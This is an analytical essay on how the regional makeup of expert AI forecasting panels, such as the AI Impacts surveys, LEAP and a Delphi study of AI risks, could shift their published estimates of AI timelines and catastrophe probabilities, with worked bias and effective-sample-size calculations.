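Economic forecasting gives a rough idea of how much being local helps. Forecasters based abroad make errors 6–9% larger than local forecasters when predicting a country's growth and inflation, and they update their forecasts about 10% less often. Differences that small would hardly justify the trouble of recruiting in another language, but the local advantage on AI policy could be a good deal larger, at least for people close to the arguments about AI inside the Chinese government. Most of those arguments are not public, whereas growth and inflation figures are.

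China specialists in Washington also tend to depend on the same translated documents and the same few outspoken scientists. If one specialist misreads Beijing, the others may well make the same mistake, so ten of them add less to a panel than ten people with separate sources would.

Foreign specialists are a poorer substitute for local experts on questions of value. An American who studies China can forecast what Chinese experts want but cannot vote on their behalf. Before publishing the results, the organisers of the next survey in China could test such forecasts by asking foreign specialists to predict, for example, what percentage of Chinese AI researchers would support a pause. Panels could rely on the specialists with more confidence if their predictions were close, but an error of 20 percentage points would make the case for asking Chinese researchers directly much stronger.

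## How far missing regions could shift the published numbers

Even without recruiting the missing experts, researchers can calculate a limit on how much they might change a forecast. The bias formula gives the shift in a panel's mean as the change in a group's share multiplied by the difference between that group's average answer and everyone else's. The shares are fairly easy to count, but the difference in answers is often a guess.

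### Catastrophe estimates

Suppose one group's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 10% and everyone else's is 5%. If the group makes up 15% of the panel, the overall mean is 5.75%. Tripling its share to 45% raises the mean by only 1.5 percentage points, to 7.25%.

In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer to the extinction question was 10% among people trained in Asia and 5% among those trained in Europe or North America. Averaging these medians can't show how a different regional mix would change the overall result. That calculation needs regional means, which Grace and colleagues don't report. For the most widely asked version of the question in 2023, they report an overall median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is much higher because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. As an illustration, if Asian-trained respondents (39% of the sample) averaged 20%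 and the others about 14%, increasing the Asian-trained share by 30 percentage points would raise the overall mean by roughly 2 points, to 18%.

The median of a combined panel lies between the medians of its groups, so any mix of these three regions would have a median between 5% and 10%. Whether it reaches 10% depends on what share of each group answers 10% or more. If 52% of Asian-trained respondents and 38% of the others did, the median would stay below 10% until the Asian-trained share of the panel reached about 86%. With 60% and 33%, it would reach 10% at a share of about 63%. Both pairs fit the published totals. A panel that matched NeurIPS 2025 by region of training would be at least 57% Asian-trained, since China alone accounts for that much, so its median could plausibly be either 5% or 10%.

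The Delphi study of AI risks published means, so the formula applies to it directly. Saeri and colleagues asked for the probability that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, by late 2030. The mean estimate, assuming organisations added no new AI-specific safeguards, was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. For dangerous AI capabilities it was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%.

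About 8% of the experts who gave a region were from Asia. Raising that to 38% would push the estimate for dangerous capabilities outside its confidence interval only if Asian experts differed from the rest by about 16 points. The count of 18 risks could change more easily. At that share, a risk with an average of 11% would drop below the 10% line if Asian experts' estimates were 3.4 points lower than everyone else's. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to their severity scale could move risks across the line.

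When a group has no members on the panel, its average could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%. If a panel with a mean of 16.2% lacked a group that made up 30% of the target population, the true mean could be anywhere from 11% to 41%, a range too wide to be useful. Assuming that the missing group's average is between half and double the panel's narrows the range to 14–21%, but this narrower range depends mostly on the assumption.

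### Timelines

The regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* allows a similar calculation for timelines. It uses the logarithm of each person's number of years, so it describes changes in the geometric mean (the average of the logarithms, converted back into years). The coefficient for North America, compared with Asia, is 1.05. Replacing 30% of a panel's members, all trained in North America, with people trained in Asia therefore multiplies the geometric mean by *e* to the power of −0.30 × 1.05, or about 0.73.

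A panel's geometric mean of 40 years would then fall to about 29 years, or anywhere from 26 to 33 given the coefficient's margin of error. Replacing Europeans instead would lower it only to 34.

The 2023 survey implies a smaller shift. Asian-trained respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years before everyone else, so adding 30 percentage points to their share would bring the overall date forward by about three years, from 2047 to 2044. This shift is approximate because the formula is exact for the probability in a given year but not for the date when that probability reaches 50%. Anyone with the regional curves could calculate the date exactly.

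Even a panel of only Asian-trained respondents would probably give around 2040, and a panel with none would give about 2051. These dates use rough estimates of 17 years for Asian-trained respondents and 28 years for the others.

### What LEAP's weights can correct

Raking, the method LEAP's organisers used to adjust for geography, corrects one characteristic at a time. Imagine a panel of 100 people, of whom 67 live in North America and 28 have ties to effective altruism, including 24 of the North Americans. The targets are 60% for North Americans and 14% for effective altruists. The organisers first give each North American a weight of 0.90 and everyone else 1.21, which brings North America's share to 60%. They then reduce the effective altruists' weights to bring their share down to 14%. But most of them are North American, so North America's share falls to 56%. The organisers correct for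 continent again, then for affiliation, and continue until both shares match their targets.

Murphy and colleagues weighted the forecasts by eight characteristics: continent, age, gender, education, experience, field, work at a top AI laboratory and ties to effective altruism. They then compared each question's median with and without the weights, expressing the change as a fraction of the forecasts' standard deviation. The typical change was zero in each of the first three survey waves, but the weights did matter for a few answers. The largest changes in the experts' medians were a fall of 0.38 standard deviations and a rise of 0.28. If forecasts on a question had a standard deviation of 20 points, a change of 0.38 would move the median by almost 8 points.

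The small typical change is weak evidence that regions agree, because the weights reduced North America's share by only five points. Even if North Americans differed from everyone else by 20 points on average, that reduction would move the mean by only one point. Cutting their share to 30% would move it by more than seven points.

The target was itself 60% North American, so the comparison provides little evidence about experts who were never on the organisers' list. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that these experts may hold different views. They could partly test this by publishing results by continent, or by repeating the weighting with a target based on where AI researchers work.

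One of LEAP's best-known figures, the 23% for "rapid" progress, is often read as the chance of that scenario, but the question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose it in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. In *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, titotal argues that respondents probably misread this long and complex question. The organisers changed the wording of their report but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. Recruiting more panelists in Asia would change what respondents who read the question correctly were predicting, because the new members would also be choosing a scenario in 2030.

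The panel's geography could affect how LEAP scores some forecasts. When no outside data are available, the organisers plan to settle questions using panelists' own estimates on the resolution date. If a mostly North American panel misjudges how widely Indonesian clinics use AI, the same mistake could appear in both the forecast and the answer used to score it.

### The cost of weighting up a few people

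Suppose 10 of LEAP's 339 experts were in China and together carried 30% of the weight. Each would carry 3%, about 14 times as much as any other panelist. If one of them changed an answer from 5% to 50%, the panel's mean would rise by 1.35 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 if any other panelist made the same change.

The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted respondents who would give an equally precise result:

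effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

With the group weighted to 30%, the panel's 339 responses are only as precise as about 95 equally weighted ones, and the margin of error nearly doubles. The table shows how quickly precision improves as more people from the group are recruited, if the panel's total size and the group's 30% weight stay the same.

| Experts in the group | Effective sample size |
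|---|---|
| 10 | 95 |
| 25 | 194 |
| 50 | 286 |
| 100 | 339 |

Fifteen more recruits would double the effective sample size, so recruiting a few dozen people would provide most of the benefit. The panel does not need to match the group's target share exactly.

When a panel has only 10 people from an underrepresented group, giving their answers more weight can make the estimate worse, because it reduces bias but adds noise. If answers vary as much as on the AI Impacts extinction question, with a standard deviation of 23 points, the bias from not weighting and the noise from weighting are about equally large when the group's true average differs from everyone else's by 7 points. If the difference is smaller, the organisers would do better to leave the panel unweighted and report that it includes few people from the group.

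This calculation also assumes that the 10 are a random sample of experts in China, which they almost certainly would not be. They might all have studied abroad or been recommended by the same colleague. The effective sample size measures only random error, so it would still be 95 in either case.

### Region compared with wording

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, question wording often affected the answers more than where respondents had trained did. The second row of the table compares the half of respondents who gave years with the half who gave probabilities, and the third compares forecasts for HLMI with forecasts for "full automation of labor".

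| Comparison | Results | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI: trained in Asia or elsewhere | Asia earlier | 11 years |
| HLMI: asked for years or for probabilities | 17 or 34 years away | 17 years |
| All tasks (HLMI) or all occupations | 2047 or 2116 | 69 years |

The gap of about 70 years is especially puzzling because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job too. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the question about occupations came after several about specific jobs.

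The published HLMI date of 2047 already combines the two ways of asking, so it is a fairer basis for comparison. The date would have been 2040 if the survey had asked only for years and 2057 if it had asked only for probabilities. An entirely Asian-trained panel would also have given a date of about 2040, and raising the Asian-trained share by 30 percentage points would have given 2044.

The 2016 regression gave a similar result. Asking experts for years instead of probabilities multiplied the typical answer by 0.71, almost the same effect as replacing 30% of the panel, all trained in North America, with experts trained in Asia. However, the estimate for wording is very imprecise, and the true effect could have been close to nothing.

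The choice of analysis also affects the published dates. Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations, and used medians instead of averaging the probabilities. His date for a 50% chance is 2073, 26 years later than the published HLMI date. That gap is about eight times the shift from raising the Asian-trained share by 30 percentage points.

In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues also report asking respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the direct answer for HLMI (24 years) than to the 93 years for all occupations. This is some reason to prefer the HLMI date, although reaching human level in one area is different from building a machine that can do everything.

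Wording also affects answers to the extinction question. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This should be no more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, which includes it. Yet the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question, the same twofold difference as between respondents trained in North America and Asia. The mean was also higher, at 19.4% compared with 16.2%. Grace and colleagues cite a much larger effect from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's report. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the organisers asked, and were much lower when people first saw examples of low-probability events.

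Regional bias can still matter when wording effects are large. Organisers can measure a wording effect by randomly assigning two versions of a question, but they can't measure regional bias this way, because the missing people never joined the panel. A broader panel would still show wording effects. In 2016, respondents trained in Asia and those trained in North America both put full automation of labor more than 70 years after HLMI on average.

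### Which numbers could move

The likely direction of a shift depends on which evidence best represents the missing experts.

| Published result | Evidence for a higher probability or earlier date | Evidence for a lower probability or later date | How robust it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 | Asian-trained respondents in the AI Impacts surveys | "After 2120" was a popular answer in Zeng and Sun's survey | Could move by a few years, probably earlier |
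| Median of 5% on the extinction question | Asian-trained respondents' median of 10% | Only 17% of Beijing students thought AI could eventually threaten humanity | Could double; a fall is also possible |
| Median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome | None: same median in every regional group | None: same median in every regional group | Robust to a different mix of the same respondents |
| At least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of 24 risks | Non-Western experts rated most harms higher in the UN's Pulse Check | No direct evidence | The count could easily change |
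| LEAP's 23% for "rapid" progress | Asian-trained respondents' earlier HLMI dates | Reported scepticism in China about intelligence explosions | Direction unknown |

On timelines, the AI Impacts surveys deserve more weight than Zeng and Sun's survey, which is older and mostly reached people outside AI. An earlier date is therefore slightly more likely than a later one.

The conflicting evidence on extinction is harder to weigh because the Beijing students were not AI experts and the Pulse Check collected no probabilities. The best guess seems to be that including the missing regions would modestly raise the mean extinction estimate, though a panel recruited mainly from Chinese companies might still lower it.

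Forecasts of very fast progress after HLMI are the most likely to fall if missing regions are added. In the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI was 20% each time. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a professor from China, said that people on the Chinese social network Weibo don't think an intelligence explosion is possible. But social media users don't represent researchers well, and adding Europeans might lower the 20% as much as adding Chinese researchers would.

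Some forecasts would probably change very little. In 2016, regional forecasts of when machines could replace truck drivers differed by at most three years. LEAP's forecast that generative AI will assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030 also seems fairly unlikely to change, because people who live in the United States have no obvious disadvantage in predicting it. Western and non-Western rankings of the main risks matched closely in the Pulse Check, which suggests that the order of those risks is more stable than their probabilities.

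The governance figures are the least certain. Researchers' average trust in the Chinese government more than doubled under a different regional mix. Nobody can recalculate the Council on Foreign Relations' forecasts the same way, because it published no regional averages.
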